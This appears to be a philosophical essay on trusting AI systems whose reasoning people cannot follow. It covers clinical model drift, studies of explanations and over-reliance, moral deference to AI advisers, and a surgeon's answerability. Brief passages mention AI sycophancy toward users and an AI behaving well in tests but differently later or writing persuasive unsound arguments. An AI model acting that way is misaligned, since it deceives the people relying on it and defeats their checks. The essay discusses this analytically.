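AI systems that have passed their tests can still go wrong. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One predicted which patients would need intensive care within a day, one predicted sepsis, one helped with diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and one used scans to predict complications. All four had met their required standards before going into use, and nobody altered them afterwards, but their predictions got worse.

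*Calibration*, the match between predicted risks and what happens, usually worsened first. If a well-calibrated system gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent risk, about 20 of them will fall ill. Kopanitsa measured calibration with a number that should be close to 1. For the intensive-care system, it was 1.01 in testing, 0.88 in the first six months of use and 0.71 after that. The system's score for ranking patients by risk hardly changed at first, going from 0.82 to 0.81, and later fell to 0.78. Ward staff were using a list based on the risk figures, but anyone who checked only the ranking would have noticed the problem late.

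The decline was more closely related to changes in how the hospitals worked than to changes in their patients. Recent measurements and laboratory results were increasingly missing from the records when the intensive-care and sepsis systems made their predictions. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* gives new laboratory hardware as another change that can make a model's predictions fail.

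A nurse who understood what the intensive-care system relied on could have guessed that missing blood results would affect it. But there is little sign in Kopanitsa's figures that staff noticed. For the two systems with records of how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, those rates were almost unrelated to the decline. Missing and late data did give early warning, and a program can count them without waiting weeks for patient outcomes. These correlations come from a single organisation, but they suggest that a simple statistical check can sometimes do what London's critics rely on understanding to do.

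### How much is it worth to notice?

Suppose an AI is right in 97 per cent of familiar cases, meaning the kind people tested it on, and in 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones, which make up a tenth of the total. A doctor working alone is right 90 per cent of the time with both kinds. The table gives the number of correct decisions for 1,000 patients. (All these figures are invented.)

| Who decides | 900 familiar cases | 100 unfamiliar cases | Total correct |
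|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor alone | 810 | 90 | 900 (90.0%) |
| The AI alone | 873 | 70 | 943 (94.3%) |
| The AI, except that the doctor spots 80 unfamiliar cases and decides them herself | 873 | 86 | 959 (95.9%) |
| The same, but she also wrongly takes over 45 familiar cases | About 870 | 86 | About 956 (95.6%) |

The doctor gets 72 of her 80 unfamiliar cases right, whereas the AI would have got 56. The AI decides the 20 unfamiliar cases she fails to spot, and gets 14 right. She does slightly worse than the AI on familiar cases, so when she decides 45 of them (5 per cent) instead of the AI, they get about three fewer right. If she took over more than about a quarter of the familiar cases, the two together would do worse than the AI alone.

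The doctor might spot the unfamiliar cases because she understands the disease. But a statistical warning system that referred 80 per cent of the unfamiliar cases and 5 per cent of the familiar ones to her would also raise the total to 95.6 per cent. This leaves the question of what understanding adds.

One answer is that somebody still has to decide the cases the warning system flags. If the doctor were right about only 70 per cent of unfamiliar cases, passing them to her would be no better than leaving them to the AI. She presumably does better because she understands the disease well enough to deal with a case unlike any she has seen.

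A warning system can also miss a problem that somebody with understanding would see. Such systems commonly look for missing data or for patients who differ from those in the records. The asthmatic patients would have triggered neither alarm, because the records contained plenty of patients like them. But their treatment was about to change, and seeing why that mattered required knowing why they had survived. Someone could write a program to look for this problem, but only after recognizing that it might arise.

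*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes something similar among people who used AI agents to build predictive models. Some participants spotted flaws in how a model framed a problem before the flaws appeared in the data. Others chose a model with a slightly lower test score because they suspected that the higher score wouldn't last. These reports don't show how often such hunches were wrong.

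A more capable AI might also have foreseen the trouble with asthma, or decided the flagged cases better than the doctor. But she would then be relying on a second AI, and would need good reasons to trust it too.

So someone or something must be able to tell when a system no longer deserves trust, but it needn't be the person who acts on its advice. A family doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug she doesn't understand, partly because other people watch for side effects and would warn her. Justified belief seems enough for her if her grounds cover the conditions she is working in and she has reason to think she would hear if those conditions changed. Nobody in the 1990s could have given a doctor that assurance about the pneumonia networks.

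### Do explanations help people know when to trust an AI?

The doctor in the example spots 80 per cent of unfamiliar cases and rarely interferes with the others, but real experts may do much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to assess, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

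To find out whether an explanation helps people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because an explanation that merely persuades will make people accept more of both.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 people saw an AI's answers to science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong, and different groups saw different kinds of explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people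 answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with AI advice that was right 60 per cent of the time.

| Task | What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | Advice without an explanation | 70% | 40% |
| | Advice with an explanation | 75% | 38% |
| Science and maths (Palod and colleagues) | Answer only | 61% | About 47% |
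| | Answer and an argument for it | 75% | About 42% |
| | Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | About 53% |
| Logic (Cohen and colleagues) | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| | Answer and an AI's explanation | 89% | 47.5% |

(For the logic questions, the last column counts only people who rejected the wrong answer and also found the right one.)

The explanations of car prices led to slightly more correct decisions, but only because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. People were no better at catching its mistakes. Arguments for an answer had a similar effect on the science and maths problems, while arguments on both sides seemed to help people reject wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, though, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

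In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions relied more on the correct ones than on the wrong ones. Explanations made people rely on the AI more but didn't make their decisions more accurate. In some cases, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

On the logic questions, by contrast, people with explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They got 72.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with the AI's 60 per cent. Perhaps this is because everything needed to answer a logic question is on the page, so a reader can check each step and the explanation gives her direct reasons for the answer. Someone who reads that a car's mileage justifies its price can't check this unless she knows the market, so the explanation mostly gives her another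 reason to trust the AI. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) draws on Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations rarely improve decisions because they rarely help people verify the answer.

This account must be incomplete. Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and everything needed was on the page there too. Yet 27 people got 37 per cent of the puzzles right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. The explanations still made them more confident. Explanations in words or coloured highlights may be hard to check against a pattern of shapes.

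Showing people the evidence can work better than giving them another AI's opinion of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers about documents. Those who saw a few relevant passages did about as well as those who saw the full text, and worked faster. Those who saw an AI's explanation of whether the text supported the answer were also fast, but they trusted the explanation too much and made more mistakes.

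Evidence can mislead people too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The researchers didn't randomize which wrong answers seemed well supported, and those questions may have been harder. The result is still worrying, because careful people are supposed to check the sources.

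Explanations may also make people neglect things they know and the AI doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired. In the second half, the researchers also told them how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and that the AI lacked this information. The personality information raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points if they saw only the AI's recommendations, but by 15 points if they also saw its reasoning at length. A doctor who has examined a patient often knows something the AI doesn't, and reading the AI's reasoning might lead her to neglect it too.

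Most of these experiments used ordinary volunteers, and the researchers made sure the AI was often wrong. Better systems will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. For now, a person who finds an AI's explanation convincing shouldn't assume that she could have spotted a wrong answer.

### When to ask for more

How much a careful person should demand before acting depends partly on the stakes. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review which concluded that people can tolerate opaque but accurate AI for low-risk screening, while high-risk treatment requires a full justification. But high stakes can also favour the opaque system, if it saves more lives than any system people can follow. When the stakes are high, people always need stronger evidence, but they need understanding only where it would reduce the risk further. In the example with 1,000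 patients, the doctor's intervention prevented about 13 wrong decisions, even after subtracting her own mistakes. That might not be worth her time if the patients had mild rashes, but it certainly would be if they had strokes.

An irreversible act can prevent people from learning that they made a mistake. If a doctor tries a drug on an AI's advice, she can see how the patient responds and stop. If she withdraws life support because an AI predicts that the patient won't recover, the patient will probably die whether or not the prediction was right. The death may even be recorded as a correct prediction, much as good treatment made asthma look protective. The doctor therefore needs to look for possible errors beforehand, and understanding why this patient is unlikely to recover helps her do so. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* adds that disputes over ending treatment often arise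 because families don't know the real reason for it, and an opaque prediction can't give them that reason. It also considers the reply that a more accurate prediction might make up for this.

Understanding matters more when the other evidence is weak. Someone who knows that several independent checkers have accepted a proof gains little further assurance by following the argument herself. But suppose an AI diagnoses a rare disease, and its record suggests a 70 per cent chance that it is right. A doctor then examines its reasons, and she would approve 90 per cent of right diagnoses but only 30 per cent of wrong ones. If she approves this one, the chance that it is right rises to 87.5 per cent. If she were no better at telling right from wrong than the people who read explanations of car prices, it would rise only to about 74 per cent. An explanation that persuades her without helping her tell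 right diagnoses from wrong ones is therefore a poor substitute for understanding.

The source might also have a reason to mislead. A company that sells an AI system benefits from favourable test results, which is one reason to want outsiders to repeat the tests. The gap between the two sets of scores for the sepsis model doesn't show that anyone was dishonest, since models often do worse in new hospitals. An AI might also behave well in tests and differently later. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that an AI's past behaviour sometimes isn't enough to determine what it will do when conditions change, because the same behaviour can fit different beliefs about the world. So a long record of good advice is weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the AI would gain more by misleading people about something important.

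An explanation from the same source doesn't remove this worry, because the source could have written it to persuade. People need checks that the source can't influence, such as a trial run by someone else or a proof checker that applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. Direct reasons are valuable here too, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on whether its source is honest. But a person has to be able to check the argument, and an AI that can reach conclusions beyond any human expert may also be able to write a bad argument whose mistake no expert can find.

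## Are moral conclusions different?

There is no equivalent of a drug trial or a proof checker for moral conclusions, and many people would feel uneasy about accepting one on trust, even from a source they thought was reliable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Nobody minds if a visitor to New York relies on the map. But if she asks the moral app whether eating meat is wrong and simply adopts its answer, something seems to be missing, even if the app is always right.

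Suppose Helen once promised her father she would never move him into a care home. He now has dementia and keeps leaving the gas on. She asks an AI what to do, and it tells her to move him.

Howell sees little wrong with Helen relying on the AI only for facts, such as how likely her father is to start a fire. He finds it somewhat troubling if she also wants it to weigh values she already holds, such as keeping promises and keeping her father safe, though people ask priests for the same kind of help. He is most troubled by what he calls *foundational* deference. An example would be if Helen had no view about whether a promise still counts once the other person has forgotten it, and simply adopted the AI's view.

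### Acting for the right reasons

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. An action has *moral worth* when someone does it for the reasons that make it right, so the second shopkeeper's action has none. Hills adds a shopkeeper who means well but gives the right change only because someone told him to. She thinks his action has no moral worth either, because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

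On this view, Helen needs to understand why moving her father is right. If she does it only because the AI said so, she isn't responding to the danger he is in. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", not someone who merely has access to one. Anyone with a reliable moral adviser on her phone would have that access.

Howell objects that people can learn a moral truth from someone else and still act on it for the right reason. In one example, Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells it because lying is wrong. Sally does better than Bobby, but Hills could reply that Sally still isn't acting on what makes lying wrong, which might be that it deceives someone who trusts her.

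Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, makes a stronger objection. In one example, Sam sees a child drowning but can't decide whether to ruin his expensive suit, so he phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Sliwa thinks what is badly wrong with Sam is that he needed to ask. Since he was unsure and knew his friend's judgement was better, he would have deserved blame for relying on his own. She compares worrying about how much credit Sam gets to worrying about whether a weak swimmer who calls a friend to jump in gets full credit for the rescue.

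Hills accepts some of this. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop after one shouldn't try to copy her. Likewise, Hills thinks some people with poor moral judgement would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. So her argument is mainly about what an ideal person would be like, and it doesn't show that Helen should ignore good advice.

Also, Hills is objecting to verdicts that people accept without reasons, but language models usually give reasons. If the AI points out that Helen made her promise before anyone knew her father would become ill, and she sees for herself why that matters, she has a reason of her own to act on.

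### What relying on an AI might do to someone

Howell doesn't think a lack of understanding fully explains the unease. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral feelings or intuitions. Urkel asks the app whether causing needless pain is bad and can then explain everything that follows from the answer. He contrasts Urkel with Ursula, who can't explain much and struggles to follow other people's explanations, but reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. By Hills's list of abilities, Urkel understands more than Ursula, yet Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks.

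He concludes that people who defer often lack virtue, which requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to support one another. Someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad may never have had the right feelings about it, and being told the answer won't produce them. Someone who learns from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may still have no wish to hear it. Similarly, someone can learn that she ought to give money to the needy and feel no inclination to do so. She may also fail to notice that her new belief conflicts with others she holds.

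Hills replies that none of this has to happen. People sometimes feel moved after someone tells them what is right, and a belief from a person's own intuition can be just as isolated from her other beliefs. Trusting a reliable adviser might even be her first step towards better judgement.

A lot probably depends on how often people ask an AI. A friend would eventually tire of Helen's questions, but she could consult an AI about everything. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that people who let AI make moral decisions for them risk losing their moral abilities. It recommends that a moral assistant instead expose its users to correct and convincing reasoning.

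Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, thinks it matters less how people first form a moral belief than why they go on holding it. Suppose someone tells you that there are arctic foxes in Kamchatka and that it would be wrong to hunt them to extinction. Nobody minds if 20 years later you still believe the first claim only because she told you, but it would be disappointing if you still had no better reason for believing the second. Knutzen's view seems right, and it means that Helen could act on the AI's advice in an emergency and think the question through afterwards.

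### The case for asking

Sliwa points out that people ask for moral advice all the time. In one of her examples, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They have an interest in thinking it would be, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain.

Helen is in a similar position. She is exhausted, and moving her father would make her life easier. She may suspect that this is affecting her judgement, but she can't tell by how much, and she may overcorrect. An AI isn't tired and wouldn't benefit from the move. But language models tend to agree with their users, so if she describes the situation in a way that favours one answer, the AI may just repeat her own view.

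Advisers can also be more skilled at moral judgement. Sliwa compares judging whether a joke is racist, or whether teasing has become bullying, to reading an X-ray, a skill people learn by seeing many examples. Someone who asks a better judge about hard cases may learn to judge them herself.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal, so morality sometimes requires them to defer to an expert. Suppose that Helen would answer 80 out of 100 moral questions correctly and an adviser would answer 95. If she relies on her own judgement, she will make 15 more mistakes, many of which will harm other people. Those people would take little comfort from her becoming a better person. Knutzen, who thinks there is a general presumption against moral deference, agrees that refusing to defer can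 be reckless.

Enoch still thinks the unease makes sense. He traces it to the emotions that go with moral judgements. These emotions are about particular things, not rightness in general. If Helen's father is frightened, we want her to care about his fear, not just about doing whatever turns out to be right. Enoch also observes that people dislike *opaque* moral evidence, which indicates that something is wrong without showing what is wrong with it. An AI's unexplained verdict is evidence of this kind.

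Enoch's argument seems strong if Helen has good reason to believe the adviser is right 95 times out of 100. But it's hard to see how she could find that out.

### Who is a moral expert?

Sarah McGrath argued in 2009 that people can't test moral judgement as they test other kinds of judgement, because "one lacks the relevant kind of independent access to the moral facts". You can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but to check a moral adviser you have to work out the right answers yourself, using the same judgement you hoped to improve on.

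*Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* makes a related point, that people trust technical experts because they assume someone could check their claims against evidence. Cholbi argues that even what makes someone a moral expert depends on moral theory. For example, someone who judges actions only by their consequences would want an adviser who predicts consequences well, while someone who thinks promises are binding regardless of the consequences might look for very different qualities.

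Sliwa has two good replies to McGrath. The first is that if people can't independently check their adviser's moral judgement, they can't check their own either, so the lack of a check gives them no reason to prefer their own. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) describes and challenges McGrath's own argument that people shouldn't regard their views on controversial moral questions as more credible than their opponents'. Sliwa's second reply is that people can check someone else's eyesight only by using their own senses, and someone else's mathematics only by using mathematical reasoning, yet they happily trust both.

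The comparison with mathematics no longer works as well, because a mathematician can now have programs check the proof and doesn't need her own opinion about the theorem.

Howell suggests another way to find an expert, in which someone who judges one range of moral questions well could test an adviser on those and then trust it on others. But this has the same problem as any test on questions unlike the ones that matter. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, so an AI that says so has given Helen little reason to trust it about her promise.

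Controversy makes it even harder to justify relying on someone else's moral judgment. Sliwa compares someone who asks a friend whether eating meat is wrong to the owner of a painting that some experts consider a real Monet and others a fake. Helen can't settle a moral question by picking one AI when thoughtful people disagree about it, just as the owner can't settle whether the painting is real by picking one expert.

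*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes all of the unease about moral deference to the fact that it is odd to defer to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If that is right, the unease should fade once people have good evidence that an AI's moral judgement is better than theirs. Howell expects it to remain, because he thinks even a perfectly reliable moral advice app would leave its users' characters no better. People can't use today's AI systems to test which explanation is right, because reasoning better than almost anyone in mathematics doesn't make those systems better judges of moral questions, such as whether to keep a promise.

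### How people rate an AI's moral advice

Researchers have often asked people to rate moral advice from language models, and the advice tends to be rated well. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing which ones GPT-4 had written. The participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those written by people.

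That comparison was between AI and undergraduates. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) instead compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated Appiah's and GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equally nuanced.

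Some of this may be due to style. A reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that people preferred GPT-4's answers because of their phrasing. To try to prevent this, a pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, which used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate.

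Even if style made no difference, high ratings wouldn't show that the advice was right. The raters used their own moral judgement, so the ratings mostly measure how well the advice fitted what they already thought. Slave owners in 1800 would have given an abolitionist's moral advice low ratings. An AI with much better moral judgement than ours might sometimes get low ratings for the same reason.

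### Whether people follow it, and why

Other studies measure whether advice changes people's minds. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people judged a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several others. They read advice from ChatGPT, with or without an argument, and the researchers told them it came from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it included an argument, and whoever they thought had written it. The researchers concluded that people were open to advice because of the dilemma itself, not because of the chatbot's skill in arguing.

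Few people ever face a trolley problem. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others, and ran three studies:

| What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human philosopher | They rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found the AI equally persuasive |
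| Whether the AI had earlier given them sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice | No effect on how persuasive it was |
| Whether the AI gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones | Good reasons persuaded people no more than none, but absurd ones may have put them off |

Landes and colleagues think that people ask themselves whether each piece of advice "seems good enough". The second result should worry even philosophers who defend moral deference, such as Sliwa and Enoch. They say that people should trust advisers they have reason to think are more reliable, but the participants ignored the AI's track record. The participants may have had some excuse, since they could see that the advice was sensible. The third result suggests that they read the reasons, at least closely enough to notice the absurd ones.

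*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, reports that an AI's advice on 18 moral dilemmas influenced people about as much as pressure from other people when the advice came with reasons, but less when it didn't. The researchers suggest that participants took the AI's arguments into their own reasoning. Hills would welcome that, but an argument can also persuade people who haven't examined it, as the experiments with explanations of car prices showed. It isn't clear why reasons mattered in this study and not in the other two.

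### Can anyone confirm a moral verdict?

Machines could check part of a moral argument. Helen's AI might argue that people should break a promise if keeping it would put the other person in serious danger, that living at home puts her father in serious danger, and that she should therefore break hers. A proof assistant could confirm that the conclusion follows, even if the argument had a million steps. A doctor's assessment and a few visits from the gas company could support the claim about danger. But no program or experiment can confirm the principle about promises.

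Mathematical proofs also start from assumptions, such as Lean's three standard axioms. But a mathematician who accepts the axioms will accept a checked theorem however strange it seems. Howell notes that in ethics, people revise their principles when these lead to a repugnant conclusion. If a million-step argument from plausible principles implied that Helen should abandon her father, she would have good reason to doubt one of the principles. So before she can rely on the argument, she has to ask whether its conclusion is believable, which is the question she wanted the machine to answer.

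Usually, then, the best way for Helen to check a moral verdict is to see whether the reasons for it are good. If she succeeds, she will also understand at least part of why it is right. So it's much harder to confirm a moral verdict without understanding it than to do the same with a theorem.

People can still know the facts a moral verdict depends on without understanding why they are true. If Helen is unsure only whether her father would be safer in a home, good statistics could settle that without explaining why. Other checks can give her some evidence about the moral part too.

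One check is consistency. She could ask the AI the same question several times, or change details that shouldn't matter, such as whether a son or a daughter made the promise. If the verdict changes, the AI has made a mistake. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. But an AI can be consistent and wrong. Howell imagines Alastair, a trained ethicist who can defend all his views and answer every objection, but made one subtle mistake long ago. Somebody also has to decide which details shouldn't matter, which is often itself a moral question.

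Experts can also grade an AI's reasoning without grading its verdict. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* describes MoReBench, a test for which more than 50 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 20 to 49 criteria for each dilemma. Some criteria check whether the model identified the relevant considerations and the people affected. An AI that failed to consider what Helen's father wants now would presumably lose marks. The criteria can expose careless reasoning, but they are only as good as the experts' own moral views. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that different tests define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities.

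The most promising check may be whether people agree with the AI after careful reflection. Researchers could record an AI's verdicts on 200 real dilemmas and keep them secret. The people facing the dilemmas would hear the best arguments on each side, from someone other than the AI, and take a few months to make up their minds. If 190 of them reached the AI's verdict, Helen would have good evidence that she would come to agree with its verdict about her father. She could therefore confirm the verdict, in a weak sense, before she understood it.

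How much this confirms depends on what moral truth is. Some philosophers think the right thing to do is simply whatever people would accept after ideal reflection, so for them the test comes close to measuring what is right. Others think everyone could reflect carefully and still be wrong. In a 2010 paper, Thomas Kelly and McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include the view that people must occasionally kill at random. She could adjust all her other beliefs to fit this one and reach reflective equilibrium, but she would still be terribly wrong. Agreement would be better evidence if it came from people who started with very different moral views, much as a proof is more credible when separately written checkers accept it.

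Helen may not have a few months. She could arrange a short, reversible stay for her father and keep thinking about the promise while he is safe. If she then decides that the AI was wrong, she should look for a mistake in her own thinking, because the AI has a good record. A mathematician who felt sure that a thoroughly checked theorem was false ought to do the same. But the AI's record consists of conclusions other people reached after careful reflection, so Helen's own conclusion is evidence of the same kind, and this time it counts against the AI.

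## Can people answer for acting on a conclusion they cannot explain?

If Helen breaks a promise to her father by moving him into a care home because an AI told her to, he may ask her why. She could say that the AI is usually right. Even if that is true and is her real reason, he would probably feel that she hadn't answered him. A doctor or official who acts on an AI's advice can also be asked to explain the decision by someone with the power to punish them.

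### Being open to the question "why?"

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon pointed out that it makes sense to ask people to defend some things about themselves but not others. It makes no sense to ask a man to justify being hungry, but you can ask him why he broke a promise, because he presumably had reasons and ought to admit it if they were bad.

Angela Smith developed this idea into a theory of responsibility as *answerability*, which means that a person can be called on to give her reasons for what she did. The theory covers more than deliberate acts. In one of Smith's examples, someone forgets a close friend's birthday. She didn't choose to forget, but her friend can still ask her to answer for it, because people tend to remember what matters to them.

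A person can be answerable for an act without having a good answer for it. A man who trips a stranger for fun is answerable for it, although he has nothing to say in his defence. On Smith's view, a surgeon who follows an AI's advice is answerable however little she knows about how it works, because she acted for reasons. Those reasons may or may not have been good enough. To answer honestly, she has to give the reasons she actually had. If she relied on the AI's record and found a medical explanation in a textbook the next day, the explanation might show that she was right, but it wasn't her reason for following the advice.

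David Shoemaker thinks Smith's theory treats different kinds of responsibility as one. In his view, answerability concerns how well someone judged what to do, while accountability concerns whether anger or gratitude is a fitting response to how much regard they showed for others. (People often use "accountability" more widely, to include punishment and duties of repair.) Suppose one surgeon studies an AI's trial results carefully but misreads them, and another never looks at them. A patient can ask both surgeons to defend their judgement, but has more reason to be angry with the second.

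### What must a person have known?

A woman flips a switch to turn on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use this example in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* to explain the knowledge condition on responsibility. A person is directly responsible for an act only if she knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing. The woman knew that she was turning on a light, so she is responsible for that. She isn't responsible for the same act under the description "electrocuting her neighbour", because she had no way of knowing that she was doing so.

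Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith described a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger, but he would if he had kept up with the medical journals. Most people would blame him, though philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the injury or only for failing to read the journals.

People seem to be at fault for not knowing something only if a careful person in their position would have known it. Blaming them for everything they could have found out would be too strict. A surgeon might be able to work out how a neural network reached its advice if she gave up surgery and studied the network for ten years, but nobody could reasonably expect that of her.

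### A surgeon's two answers

Suppose Martin, who is 68, has an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill him. It is 5.6 centimetres wide, and surgeons usually consider operating on a man once the bulge reaches 5.5. His surgeon consults an AI that predicts whether a patient is more likely to survive with or without the operation, and the AI recommends waiting.

Researchers had tested the AI on 2,000 patients whom it advised to wait. They chose half of them at random to have the operation anyway. Two years later, 60 of the 1,000 who had the operation had died, compared with 30 of the 1,000 who waited. (The AI and these figures are invented.) The surgeon decides not to operate, and Martin asks her why. She can tell him this:

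> An AI system recommended against operating, and I followed its recommendation. In a trial, among patients for whom it recommended waiting, those who waited were half as likely to die within two years as those who had the operation anyway. The trial included many men your age with aneurysms this size. I checked that the system had your latest scan and test results, and the hospital regularly checks the system's predictions against what happens to our patients. We'll scan you again in three months.

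These are reasons for trust. The surgeon can't give him direct reasons, which might have sounded like this:

> Your aneurysm has an even shape, so it's unlikely to burst soon. But your kidneys are weak, and the operation could make them fail. If they were healthier, I would operate.

All of this might be true, but she doesn't know whether it is, so she can't say what would have had to be different about Martin for her to operate.

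The first answer is quite a good reply to Martin because it gives him an idea of the risks on each side, which he needs to decide whether he can live with the bulge. He might still want the operation, and the surgeon shouldn't talk as if the AI had settled the matter. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the important risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives.

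But the first answer includes nothing about Martin himself apart from his age and the size of the bulge. If his brother died of a burst aneurysm, Martin can't tell whether the AI took that into account. The second answer would show him that his surgeon was thinking about his kidneys and not his family history, so he could mention his brother's death. He couldn't check what she said about his kidneys, though, and would have to take that on trust too.

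A hospital board would mainly want to know whether the surgeon should treat other patients the same way. The first answer covers most of what the board needs. The second is less useful, because a convincing explanation of one patient's case doesn't show that following the AI saves lives. But if several patients died while waiting, the board would need someone who could find out what was going wrong, and the surgeon couldn't tell that person where to start looking. The board would also have to answer for approving the system.

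Suppose that Martin's aneurysm bursts after six weeks and his family sues. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have done what the surgeon did, and whether their opinion had a logical basis. If other surgeons would also have followed the AI, the clinical trial could provide that basis, and the first answer would probably be a good defence. The second answer would help only if it had been among her reasons at the time, and the family's barrister would question that if she first gave it in court.

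The first answer wouldn't excuse her in every case. If Martin had told her about a new pain in his back, which can mean that an aneurysm is about to burst, she should have asked whether the trial included patients with that symptom. If it didn't, she couldn't use the AI's record as an excuse. But if he had no symptoms, nobody in her position could have known that his aneurysm would burst so soon. She knew there was some risk and can answer for taking it.

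### Experts and officials already cite their sources

Magistrates convict drunk drivers on evidence from breath-testing machines that few of them could explain. A magistrate asked to defend a conviction can say that the machine was an approved type and had passed its calibration test. If that answer were unacceptable, few officials could answer for their decisions. Doctors have relied on clinical trials in the same way, as London's example of lithium shows.

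The breath-testing machine differs from the AI because someone can explain how it works. If a driver says his diabetes caused the reading, the court can ask a chemist whether that is possible. Perhaps nobody can explain why the AI advised Martin to wait. If he asks whether his brother's death should have changed the advice, the researchers might have to look for trial patients with the same family history, and there may be too few to give an answer.

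Reasons for trust therefore give the surgeon a good answer about patients like Martin, but a much weaker one if Martin gives her a reason to think he is different from those patients. The same is true of lithium and many other treatments, and people don't usually conclude that doctors can't answer for prescribing them.

### Planning and contesting

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify bad teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Kate Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people sometimes have a right to more than an assurance that a decision was sound.

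Vredenburgh bases the right on *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to stand up for one's interests when dealing with an institution. People need to know the rules so that they can plan. A teacher who doesn't know what the model rewards, for example, can't try to do better next year. People also need to contest mistakes and unfair decisions, and to have a say in the rules. She compares people who can't do these things to Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him what he is accused of.

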